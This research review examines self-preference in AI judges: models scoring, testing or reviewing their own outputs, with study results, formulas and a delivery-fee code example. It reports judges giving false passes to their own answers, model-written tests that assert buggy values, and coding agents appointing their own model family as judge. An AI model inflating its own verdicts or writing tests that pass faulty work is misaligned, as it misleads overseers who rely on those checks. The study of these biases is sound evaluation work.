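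Pombal and colleagues fitted a regression to about 212,000 verdicts to find out which criteria are most affected. When the output was the judge's own, the extra odds of a false pass were roughly twice as high for criteria on emergency referrals, and for those on global health, as for criteria with no topic label. For criteria on communication the estimate was 6.5 times, but the interval runs from about 1.1 to 38, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Criteria that penalise bad behaviour raised the odds by only 8%. A developer with limited access to physicians could have them check the emergency-referral verdicts first, because a false pass there is also likely to do the most harm.

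### Taking the rubric away

Ansari and colleagues also measured self-preference without a rubric. In the ranking experiment described earlier, the eight judges scored each medical answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness before ranking the answers. On a random 100 of the 620 questions, the judges also ranked the answers without any criteria. Without the criteria, they placed their own answers 1.26 positions higher than the other judges did, compared with 1.22 with the criteria. The rankings made with and without criteria agreed on 91.5% of pairs.

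Ansari and colleagues' test doesn't support their broad conclusion that rubric design isn't an effective way to control self-preference. The rubric had five general headings, which left the judge to decide what counts as accurate or complete, and the instructions said the ranking need not follow the scores. Removing such a rubric takes away very little guidance. A list of specific requirements for each question might have made a difference.

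Hiding the models' names didn't reduce the bias either. On the same 200 questions, the bias averaged 1.24 positions with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. It varied far more between judges, from 0.32 positions for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The same judge can appear to favor or underrate its own answers depending on whether the researcher uses its rankings or its scores. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 positions higher than the other judges did but scored them 0.75 points lower on the five-point scale. The score comparison doesn't adjust for how strictly a judge scores in general, so a judge that gives every answer a low score will appear to underrate its own. The ranking comparison avoids this problem, but Ansari and colleagues had not yet completed their check against physicians.

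### Exam questions with official answers

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found no self-preference at all. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The same six configurations then graded every answer three times, using the exam boards' official answers and marking criteria where these existed. The average scores, as a share of full marks, were:

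| | Luna's answers | Sonnet's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Luna as judge | 0.874 | 0.886 |
| Sonnet as judge | 0.861 | 0.864 |

The method of Awuni and colleagues holds the answers fixed and changes the judge. By this method, Luna scored its own answers 0.013 higher than Sonnet scored them. But Luna also scored Sonnet's answers 0.022 higher than Sonnet did, so it was simply the more generous judge, and slightly less generous to its own answers than to Sonnet's.

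Lin also removed parts of the rubric for twelve of the questions. When the judges had the official answer but not the criteria, they agreed as well as before (0.888 on a scale where 1 means interchangeable judges, compared with 0.880). When Lin removed the official answer too, agreement dropped to 0.628 and scores rose by 7 percentage points. The questions least affected were those a judge could solve for itself, such as maths problems.

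This suggests that the official answer accounts for most of the rubric's effect, but it doesn't show that the official answer removes self-preference. Lin reports the comparison between Luna and Sonnet only for the full rubrics, so we don't know whether each judge starts to favour its own answers when the official answer is removed. Eight of the 24 questions never had an official answer. The study also used only one model per family and no human grader, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

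Two other studies use human scores as a reference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares judges' rubric scores with human scores of the same answers. After adjusting for answer quality and for whatever all the judges from other families saw in a model's answers, it found that sharing a family with the model changed a judge's scores by at most 0.035 standard deviations, and none of these effects was statistically significant. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) had professionals in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting write criteria for long reports. At high reasoning effort, OpenAI's o3 scored its own reports 2.0 points higher than the human experts did, compared with 0.8 points higher for Grok 4's reports and 0.5 for DeepSeek-R1's. Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 showed no clear preference for their own reports.

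### What could reconcile the results

The studies disagree partly because they measure bias differently. Pombal and colleagues count only criteria that the output actually failed, while Wang and colleagues, like Lin, average over all criteria, including the many that good answers meet. The answers in Lin's experiment lost about 13% of the marks. If a judge had wrongly restored a tenth of the marks its own answers lost, their average would have risen by only 1.3 percentage points, which would be hard to detect with 24 questions. GPT-5's bias on code would also look small as an average. A study can therefore find no bias in average scores even when the judge has a serious false-pass problem.

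The measures can't explain everything, because Ansari and colleagues found a large effect in rankings of whole answers. How much a judge has to work out for itself probably matters more. An exam grader with the official answer can often just compare two texts. A unit test also fixes the right result, but the judge must still work out what the code will do, and a model that misunderstood its own code while writing it may misunderstand it again. A medical judge asked "How factually accurate is the response?" has nothing to compare the response with, so it has to rely on its own beliefs. This explanation fits the size of the effects reasonably well, though no study has varied how much the judge must work out while keeping the models and the measure the same.

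If this explanation is right, a developer should put the correct answer into the criterion whenever someone knows it, although the judge may still not use it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges often fail to follow a supplied answer that conflicts with what they learned in training. The experiments deliberately swapped in different answers, so they don't show how often judges override correct ones. But the same conflict arises when a judge has learned the same error as the generator and the criterion supplies the correct answer.

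The choice of reference can also hide self-preference or make it appear where there is none. A vote that includes models related to the judge understates the judge's bias, as GPT-oss-120B's change from 1.00 to 1.26 shows. Comparing a judge with other models can make it look biased when it alone is right. Using programs or human experts as the reference avoids both problems, and among the studies that do this, only the coding results show a large effect.

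In the experiments by Pombal, Ansari, Lin, Wang and their colleagues, benchmark designers, physicians, exam boards and other professionals wrote the criteria, although GPT-5.6 Sol, a relative of Luna, extracted the exam rubrics from the official files. The experiments therefore can't show the effect of a judge omitting criteria. A judge that also wrote the criteria could leave out requirements that its own outputs fail, and the self-preference ratio would not reflect the omission because it doesn't count defects that no criterion covers.

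## When one model writes the test and scores it

The closest measurements of what happens when one model both writes and applies the criteria come from experiments in which a model writes the test questions instead of the rubric. Like criteria, questions partly determine what affects the score, because a weakness that no question tests can't lower it.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tried this with machine translation in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language direction, and all three models translated every text. The main results cover translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, in which the models are less fluent. Xu and colleagues avoided major languages because nearly every translation from Chinese scored close to full marks, so bias would be hard to detect.

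For each text, they turned the scores into ranks, with 1 as the best. A model's bias is its rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other models' tests:

$$\text{bias}_i = \theta_{i,i} - \frac{1}{|M|-1}\sum_{o \neq i}\theta_{i,o}$$

Here $\theta_{i,o}$ is the average rank of model $i$'s translations on the test that model $o$ runs, and $|M|$ is the number of models. A negative value means the model ranks itself better than the others rank it. When Claude wrote the texts and scored the translations, its average rank was 1.12. It got 1.56 on Gemini's test and 1.78 on GPT-4.1's, an average of 1.67, so its bias was −0.55. All three models ranked themselves first, and Gemini and GPT-4.1 both ranked Claude last. A developer who asked any of the three to find the best translator would have ended up with the model that ran the test.

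| Who wrote the texts | Who scored the translations | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | MetricX-QE | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| The model | The model | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |
| People | The model | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |

MetricX-QE is a neural network that was built to score translations and is unrelated to the three models. Using the model that wrote the texts as the scorer instead increased the bias in all three cases. Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and scoring compound.

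The last row weakens this conclusion. Xu and colleagues put those figures in an appendix and warn that they aren't directly comparable, because they use different human-written texts. Still, Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed more bias when they only scored than when they also wrote the test. If the two biases added up, the middle row would be −0.43, −0.68 and −0.40, and only Claude's actual figure is that large. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model shouldn't score a test it has written, but only Claude's result suggests that self-scoring gets worse when the model also writes the test.

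### How a model's own test favours it

Xu and colleagues trace the bias to the way models write in languages they know poorly. Their prompts specified a topic, style and length to force variety, but the models still repeated themselves. On a measure of overlap in short character sequences, GPT-4.1's Bemba texts scored 37.8 against its own texts on other topics and about 32 against the other models' texts. Heavy, looping repetition appeared in 22% of Gemini's texts, including an Aymara text about mobile phones that ends by repeating the word "lurawinak" dozens of times.

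A model also seems to translate its own odd texts better than rival models do. Gemini turned the looping phone text into a normal English paragraph. When translating Gemini's looping Bemba texts, Gemini kept the repetition 81% of the time, GPT-4.1 87% and Claude 95%. In Aymara the difference was only four points. Xu and colleagues suggest that when the model scores the result, it also gives high marks to patterns it recognises as its own. They didn't test for recognition, and the evidence for it elsewhere is mixed. The loops can't fully explain the bias, because Claude showed the largest bias in the combined role and its texts had no loops.

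A model may also write a test that suits its own abilities. The error score for translations of Gemini's Bemba texts was 2.7 when Gemini also wrote a reference translation and 8.5 when it wrote only the text. This resembles a model leaving out criteria that it can't meet. The other two models' scores changed much less, and the figures don't show whether Gemini's texts also became easier for the other models. When the models wrote only the texts, the biases on Bemba were still −0.52 for Gemini, −0.25 for GPT-4.1 and −0.76 for Claude.

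### Where the bias shrinks

When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, the bias stayed within about 0.15 of zero. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the models' fluency, since all three write varied English with few telltale habits. But the models' writing habits can't explain why the same contrast appears when people wrote all the texts. The judges' biases on those translations were −0.30 to −0.44 for translation into English and −0.11 to 0.10 for translation out of it. Perhaps a model that misreads a Bemba sentence while translating it misreads it the same way while scoring, but the experiment doesn't test this.

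Xu and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by making the tests more varied. From each model's 200 texts, they picked the 50 least like the model's other texts, the 50 most like them, and 50 at random. The table shows the bias averaged over Bemba and Aymara.

| Texts | Scored by | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most alike | MetricX-QE | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| Random | MetricX-QE | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
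| Most varied | MetricX-QE | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |
| Most alike | The model | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| Random | The model | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| Most varied | The model | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

Improving a test doesn't remove the bias of the model that scores it. With the independent metric, variety helped all three models. When the models scored their own tests, variety helped Gemini but made almost no difference to the other two compared with a random choice, which is what a developer would otherwise use.

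To check for bias outside translation, Xu and colleagues had the three models write chat prompts, answer them and score the answers. On Bemba prompts, the biases were −0.385 for Gemini, −0.218 for GPT-4.1 and −0.180 for Claude. On English and Korean prompts, the biases were near zero for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's were −0.205 and −0.208, about the same as in Bemba. The paper's description of the English and Korean biases as near zero is therefore wrong for GPT-4.1.

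These results come from three models that are more than a year old, mostly on languages that few evaluations use, so they probably overstate the bias in ordinary English-language work. The reference is also weak, because each model's "true" rank comes only from the other two models' judgments. But the experiment may understate the problem in another way, because Xu and colleagues gave every judge the same instructions for scoring from 1 to 6. When a model also writes the rubric, its mistakes about what counts as a good translation can affect the score too.

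Having one model write and score the test worked better when that model wasn't also being tested. All three evaluator models ranked the open-weight models Gemma 3, Mistral Large and Qwen3 in the same order on Bemba. They showed little bias, except for GPT-4.1, which favored Qwen3.

### Wrong answers in the key

An answer key is more like a rubric than a text for translation is, because it states which answers pass. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests with answer keys and then take them. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models, and compared this ratio on the model's own test with its ratio on a human-written benchmark. On average, the ratio was 0.103 higher on the model's own maths test and 0.058 higher on its own test of language understanding. A model that is average on human-written maths questions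 would look about 10% better than average on questions it wrote itself.

Yuan and colleagues then isolated three possible causes. In maths, having a model reword human-written questions in its own style raised its ratio by 0.021. Letting the model choose the questions, with OpenAI's o3-mini rewording and answering them in place of a human, raised it by 0.025. Keeping the human questions but using the model's answers as the key raised it by 0.092. The answer key also had the largest effect in language understanding, at 0.055 compared with less than 0.01 for each of the others. The three effects must overlap, because they add up to more than the total in both subjects, but their order is clear.

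Suppose a model gets 12 for a problem whose answer is 15. It writes 12 in the key, gives the same answer when it takes the test, and earns the mark. A better model that answers 15 loses the mark. Even a perfect judge would give the same verdicts if it followed the key, so this counts as an omission. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that when a model writes checks for facts, a factual error matters much more than a familiar style.

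Their remedy is to combine tests from several models. They first had the models share ideas for questions, reword one another's questions, and look at one another's answers before settling the answer key. These steps reduced the bias in maths only from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining the tests then reduced it to 0.022, and giving more weight to the less biased tests lowered it further to 0.014.

Much of that drop is probably dilution. With three models contributing, the bias was 0.031, about a third of 0.100, as one would expect if each model still favoured itself on the third of the questions it wrote. The answer keys improved little, with their accuracy, as judged by o3-mini, rising only from 87.7% to 89.2%. The combined tests ranked models more as human-written benchmarks do (the average correlation rose from 0.655 to 0.833), so they are better for choosing between models. But about one answer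 in nine in the keys was still wrong, and any model that makes the same mistake will be marked correct.

### Judges that trained the generator

A judge from another company can still be related to the generator. Companies often train a small model on answers written by a larger one, and the larger model may later judge the smaller one's work. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a judge favours its own student. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers, and had the three teachers judge the students against one another.

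Let $W_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons that teacher $i$'s student wins when teacher $j$ judges, and let $A_i$ be the average of $W_{ii}$ and $W_{ij}$. The preference leakage score for two teachers is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right)$$

If each student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the score is 20%. For the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% with Mistral students and 21.9% with Qwen students. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero with both. A score near zero doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama judge fairly, because a preference they share doesn't affect the score.

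With Mistral students, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash were replaced with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are from the same series. It was 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, though weaker judges may also just be less consistent.

Style explains part of the leakage. The teachers couldn't reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small text classifier could tell which teacher had trained a student 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as maths. A shared style is less dangerous than a shared false belief, but it can still lead a judge to accept a defective answer. On comparisons with human verdicts, GPT-4's rate of wrongly preferring its students' answers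 was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of wrongly preferring the other model's.

### Coding agents that appoint their own model

In many projects, a coding agent sets up the evaluation, and the developer may never check which model it chose as the judge. *The Quiet Bundling*, an article on the Free Systems blog, describes an experiment that tested which judges two coding agents choose: Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3. The researchers gave each agent 30 scenarios, such as certifying an election or reviewing a clinical trial, and asked it to appoint a model as judge. In half the scenarios, the agent had to assign a judge to each of four models' outputs.

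When free to choose, both agents nearly always chose their own model. Codex did so less often when it had a list of four models, and it tended to choose Claude when the prompt said that Claude was more reliable. Claude Code still chose Claude 92% of the time when the prompt recommended GPT. When the researchers gave the same tasks to Opus 4.6 without the Claude Code software, the figure was 7%. Claude Code's preference therefore seems to come mainly from the instructions and tools that Anthropic supplies with it, and changing them could remove the preference.

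In a separate test, the agents reviewed 25 pieces of Python code that the researchers had randomly labelled as the work of Claude, Codex, a human or an unspecified author. Neither agent showed a meaningful preference for code labelled as its own company's. This doesn't conflict with GPT-5's high false-pass rate on its own code in the experiment by Pombal and colleagues, because a false label tests whether a judge favours a name but doesn't give it code that contains its own misunderstandings.

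The experiment doesn't measure whether the agents' evaluations let more defects through. An agent may also have a harmless reason to choose its own company's model, since it is probably most familiar with that model's interface. The practical risk is that a developer asks an agent to write a program and then add an evaluation, and the agent writes the criteria and picks its own model as judge. One model family then writes the program, sets the criteria and judges the result, without anyone having decided that it should.

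### The missing experiment

To find out what combining the roles costs, a researcher would have to vary all three independently. With three models, each would answer the same tasks, write a rubric for every task, and apply every rubric to every answer. This gives 27 combinations of generator, criteria writer and judge, in three of which one model does everything. Experts or programs would establish beforehand which answers are defective. The share of defects that pass could then be modelled as

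$$U_{gcj} = \mu + a_g + b_c + d_j + \alpha[g{=}c] + \beta[g{=}j] + \gamma[c{=}j] + \delta[g{=}c{=}j]$$

$g$ is the generator, $c$ the criteria writer and $j$ the judge. The terms $a_g$, $b_c$ and $d_j$ allow for generators whose mistakes are hard to spot, weak criteria writers and lenient judges. Each bracket is 1 if the same model holds the roles named in it and 0 otherwise. So $\alpha$ is the harm from letting the generator write its own criteria, $\beta$ is the harm from letting it judge itself, and $\gamma$ is the effect of having a judge apply criteria it wrote, which could be helpful if a model understands its own wording best. $\delta$ is any extra effect of giving one model all three roles.

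A developer could use these numbers to decide which role to separate first. If $\alpha$ were 12 percentage points and $\beta$ only 3, with the other two effects near zero, an outside rubric would help four times as much as an outside judge. The researcher should also record whether each rubric covers each defect, to distinguish omissions, which depend only on the generator and the criteria writer, from false passes, which can depend on all three models.

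No study published by early December 2026 appears to have had one model both write the scoring criteria and apply them. *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each wrote 35 questions, answered all 420, and scored all the answers from 1 to 10, but people wrote the scoring instructions.

When other models judged the answers, a model scored on average only 0.04 points higher on its own questions than on the others'. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.41 points higher on its own, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.47 points lower. Writing the questions seems to give little advantage when another model scores the answers, which agrees with the small biases that Xu and colleagues found for English texts. One reason may be that models think of similar questions. A human check reduced the 420 questions to 346 distinct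 tasks, and 11 of the questions came word for word from two or more models. Using a different model to write a test may change the test less than a developer expects.

Margalit and colleagues also compared self-scores with other models' scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions with known answers. The other models' scores had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy, and the self-scores only 0.54. Some of this difference comes from how strict each judge is rather than from favouritism, because each self-score comes from a single judge, while the other scores are averaged across eleven models.

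Two related projects use panels of models, so their results are weak evidence about one model working alone. In *AutoBench*, Loi, Muià and colleagues (2025) had 12 open-weight models take turns writing tasks, while all of them answered and judged. The panel's ranking correlated at 0.78 with MMLU-Pro results, compared with 0.61 when a single model judged. The researchers warn that such a panel could become an "echo chamber" that reinforces shared weaknesses. *Language Model Council* (2024) reports that a panel's rankings hardly changed when its members could no longer grade themselves, as one would expect when each member has only one vote among many.

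| Study | Generator | Writer of the test or criteria | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pombal and colleagues | Varies | Fixed | Varies |
| Lin | Varies | Fixed | Varies |
| Siro and colleagues | Fixed, existing texts | Varies | Varies |
| Xu and colleagues | Varies | Varies, texts only | Varies, but no model scores another model's test |
| Margalit and colleagues | Varies | Varies, questions only | Varies |

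The main obstacle is knowing which answers are defective, not the number of model calls. With 500 tasks, the full design needs 13,500 judgments of whole answers, and Margalit and colleagues collected 55,440 under each of three conditions. HealthBench's physician-written criteria could help identify defects in medical answers, although physicians miss things too. Planting errors in good answers would be easier, but the generator wouldn't treat a planted error as correct, so this method would leave out the case in which one model is most likely to fail in all three roles.

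Margalit and colleagues have released their raw scores, which may already contain a partial answer. Every model scored its own answers and the other models' answers, both on questions it wrote and on questions the others wrote. A reanalysis could therefore check whether models overrate themselves more on their own questions, though it would not show whether writing the criteria has the same effect.

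## How seeing the work changes the check

A developer with only one model can still control what the model sees. The model can test a program in the conversation where it wrote the program or in a new one. The weights are the same either way, so comparing the results shows how much harm the shared context does.

Software suits this comparison because running the tests replaces the judge. Each unit test is a criterion that asserts what the code should return. A failed assertion always fails the test, so $s$ is effectively zero and $U = m$. If a fault gets through, either no test covered it or a test asserted the wrong value, which counts as an omission for the same reason a wrong answer in an answer key does.

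### Triggering a fault and detecting it

Suppose a shop charges 5 euros for delivery, but delivers free for orders of 50 euros or more. A model writes this function:

```python
def delivery_fee(order_total):
    if order_total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The comparison should be `>=`, so a customer who spends exactly 50 euros wrongly pays for delivery. Here are four tests that a model might write:

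| Test | Faulty code returns | Correct code returns | Result on faulty code | Result on correct code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fee for 80 is 0 | 0 | 0 | pass | pass |
| The fee for 50 is 5 | 5 | 0 | pass | fail |
| The fee for 50 is 3 | 5 | 0 | fail | fail |
| The fee for 50 is 0 | 5 | 0 | fail | pass |

The last three tests *trigger* the fault, because the faulty and correct functions give different results for an order of 50, but only the last one *detects* it. The second test is the most harmful, because it passes on the faulty code and would fail once someone fixed it. A model that can see the code can easily write such a test by working out what the code returns for 50 and using that as the expected value.

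### Tests written before and after the code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write tests for their own faulty programs. Each model first wrote ten solutions to every task in three sets of Python problems. The researchers kept solutions that ran but gave wrong output, and dropped any that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests. For each task, they then chose the remaining solution with the least obvious fault. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's correct solution.

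When a model wrote tests in a new conversation, from the task description alone, the tests detected about 25% of the faults. When it wrote them in the conversation that already contained its program, they detected about 14%. The difference was statistically significant for all five models. In a third condition, the researchers pasted the program into a new conversation along with the task description. The table shows how many percentage points each model's detection rate fell compared with seeing only the description.

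| Model | Program pasted into a new conversation | Program written earlier in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 7.9 |

The two columns are similar, so most of the harm seems to come from seeing the program, whether or not the model wrote it in that conversation. Removing the description and leaving only the program lowered detection by just another 1.9 points on average, so the models apparently made little use of the description once they could see code.

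Models that saw the program and reasoned step by step before writing tests still had a detection rate 13.4 points lower than models that saw only the description. The gap was the same when they checked and revised their tests, and slightly larger when they summarised the program first. Writing more tests didn't help either. With the self-checking prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests but detected fewer faults than it did with the 4,374 it wrote from the description alone.

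The tests written from the description often triggered fewer faults than the others but detected more. This suggests that seeing the program mainly leads to wrong expected values, as in the second test for the delivery fee, though Konstantinou and colleagues didn't check the assertions directly.

A developer can act on this with almost no extra effort, by having the model write the tests before the code or in a new conversation. But about 75% of the faults still went undetected, partly because the researchers selected faults that were hard to find. The model had also made each fault itself, so the same misunderstanding may have affected its tests. No other model wrote tests for the same programs, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the 75% comes from shared weights. The figure may also slightly overstate the problem, because a test like the third one in the delivery example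 doesn't count as a detection but would at least make a developer look at the code.

Further evidence suggests that missing context only partly explains low detection. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that model-written tests detected at most about 30% of faults, even when the model had inputs that trigger the fault and an explicit description of the correct behaviour. That study also kept only the hardest faults.

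### Code that misguides the tester

Seeing faulty code leads to worse tests even when the tester didn't write the code. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026), eleven models wrote tests for 318 Java methods from open-source projects, each with a real bug and a later fix. The models wrote their tests after seeing either the faulty or the fixed version. The researchers call a test *misguided* if it passes on the faulty version and fails on the fixed one, and *effective* if it does the opposite.

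When models wrote tests with the fixed code in view, 8.5% of the tests were effective and 0.5% were misguided. With the faulty code in view, the effective share fell to 3.0% and the misguided share rose to 3.8%. The models that wrote the largest share of effective tests from fixed code also tended to write the largest share of misguided tests from faulty code, with a correlation of 0.72.

A developer doesn't have the fixed version, so Zhao and colleagues instead had the model read the faulty method and briefly describe what it was meant to do. The model then wrote tests from this description without seeing the code. In an improved version, the model first looked for logical mistakes and missing safeguards, then described the method as it would work once corrected.

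| What the model saw when writing tests | Misguided tests | Effective tests | Methods with a detected fault, of 318 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 3.8% | 3.0% | 45 |
| Faulty code and description | 3.8% | 3.2% | 52 |
| Faulty code, with instructions to look for mistakes first | 3.9% | 3.1% | 54 |
| Neither code nor description | 1.6% | 2.5% | 55 |
| Description only | 2.7% | 4.5% | 73 |
| Improved description only | 1.9% | 5.0% | 87 |

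The description helped substantially only when it replaced the code. When models could still see the code, adding a description or telling them to look for mistakes raised the number of detected faults by less than ten. Models that saw neither the code nor the description, only the method's name and its surroundings, detected more faults than models that saw the faulty code. But nearly half of their tests failed on both versions, so a developer would have to deal with many useless alarms.

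The remedy depends on a correct description, but the same model writes that description with the faulty code in view. Two experienced programmers read all 318 improved descriptions by Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that 15% preserved the bug and 62% described the correct behaviour. Even when the description was correct, the model's tests detected the fault in only 80 of 198 methods.

The same danger exists for regression tests, which check that later changes don't alter a program's behaviour. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) found that model-written regression tests enforced an injected fault 3.5 to 6.5 times as often as they revealed it, depending on the project. By design, such tests treat the program's current behaviour as correct, so passing them all isn't evidence that the program works.

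### Hiding the code is not enough

A tester that hasn't seen the code still needs to know what the code should do. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) had Claude models write small Python functions from short requests that left out some of the rules, such as how to handle malformed input. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests without seeing the functions. It caught 2 of 30 bugs when it planned its tests from the request alone and 27 when it also had the full rules as a plain paragraph. With the rules as a checklist and one test for each rule, it caught all 30.

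The researchers designed these tasks so that the request hid important rules, and they found no benefit on algorithmic problems that were already well specified. The result still limits what a new conversation can do. If the person who made the request never said what should happen to an empty input, a tester can only guess, however well the developer separates it from the code.

Konstantinou and colleagues also tried vaguer task descriptions, with a milder result. Tests written from the vague descriptions still detected 11 to 14 percentage points more faults than tests written from the full description and the code together. Those tasks were basic programming exercises, where a model can usually guess what a vague description means. A company's refund policy or the format of its internal files would be much harder to guess.

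### A test for a known bug

The best-looking result for model-written tests comes from *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt et al., 2026). On 29 real bugs from open-source Python projects, tests by Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 20 (69%), while the projects' existing human-written tests detected 5 (17.2%). The two sets executed similar shares of the code, 88.5% and 84.8% of lines, so a developer who looked only at coverage would have seen almost no difference.

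But the model had much more information. Its prompt could include a description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, while people had written the existing tests before the bug was discovered or without reference to it. Vathana and colleagues say a fair comparison of ability would give human testers the same information. Their experiment shows that a model can often turn a known bug into a test that will catch the bug if it returns, which is useful just after a developer fixes one. It doesn't show that models are better than people at finding bugs nobody has noticed.

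The experiment suggests that seeing faulty code is harmless, or even helpful, when the model can also see what is wrong with it. A patch shows the faulty lines next to the corrected ones, so the model has no reason to take the faulty behaviour as intended. Even when the model saw the patch, the tests missed 9 of the 29 bugs.

### Reviewing finished work

A reviewer has to see the work, so the developer can hide only the conversation that produced it. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested whether hiding it helps, using ten Python functions, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all thirty in Korean, and each contained five planted errors. The same model then reviewed each item, either in the original conversation or in a new one that contained only the item. A program matched the reviewer's findings to the planted errors.

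| Review | Planted errors found (recall) | Findings that matched an error (precision) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Original conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Second review in the original conversation | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

F1 combines recall and precision into one score that is high only if both are high. The first version of the paper reported an F1 of 24.6% for the original conversation and a significantly higher one for the new conversation. Song later excluded one of the three runs in the original conversation, because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Without that run, the difference is 1.5 points and no longer significant ($p = 0.26$). The reviewer in the original conversation found slightly more of the planted errors, and the new conversation scores higher only because it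 produced fewer false alarms.

The comparison also changes more than the context. Reviews in the original conversation were in Korean, and those in the new one were in English. Models may reason better in English, but the matching program compared findings with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have missed some matches in the English reviews. The language difference could therefore have favoured either side. Song (2026) adds in a later paper, *When Does a Second Model Help*, that the reviewer in the new conversation didn't see the original request.

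Planted errors are also a weak test of shared context. They didn't come from a misunderstanding by the model, so the conversation probably contained no reasoning that defended them. The clearest result is that a review in a new conversation beat a second review in the original one ($p = 0.004$), though the difference in language affects this comparison too.

Repeated reviews in new conversations find a few more errors but raise many more false alarms. *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) reused the thirty items, with nearly all reviews in Korean and an improved matching program. A single review found 2.6 of the 5 planted errors on average and raised 5.2 false alarms. Adding a second, independent review brought the totals to 3.1 errors and 9.7 false alarms. When the second reviewer instead saw the first reviewer's questions and answers to them, the totals were 3.0 and 8.5. Some reviewers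 in that condition started criticising the answers rather than the work.

Song concludes that one review is best, because F1 fell from 0.376 to between 0.263 and 0.303. This conclusion depends on F1, which weights missed errors and false alarms about equally. The second independent review reduced the share of missed errors from 47% to 38%, but added about ten false alarms for each extra error found. That may be worthwhile for a medical device, if someone has time to sort through the findings, but it isn't for a blog post. Keeping only findings that two of three separate reviews agreed on gave the best F1, 0.393, but this discards any error that only one review caught.

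Reviews from separate sessions with the same model therefore differ quite a lot. In Song's later data, two such reviews both caught only 52% of the errors that at least one of them caught. The overlap was 37% to 46% when the second reviewer was a different model.

### Judging an action the model has just taken

The evidence against sharing a conversation is stronger when a model judges its own recent actions. For example, a coding agent may write a patch and then decide whether it is safe to merge. The simplest way to get that decision is to ask in the same conversation, which also takes less compute because the provider can reuse the text it has already processed.

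In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in three arrangements. In the first, the model produced an item and rated it in the same reply. In the second, it rated the item in its next reply. In the third, a user message presented the same item for rating in a new conversation. Because the item stayed the same, a difference in the ratings can't come from a difference in quality or style.

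In one experiment, models wrote patches for real software problems and rated their correctness, and the projects' own tests determined which patches worked. Khullar and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

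| Arrangement | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Rating in a new conversation | 0.99 |
| Rating in the next reply | 0.92 |
| Rating in the same reply | 0.89 |

At a score of 0.89, a broken patch is rated above a working one in about 11% of random pairs, compared with 1% in a new conversation. Ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, which undermines a check meant to find broken patches.

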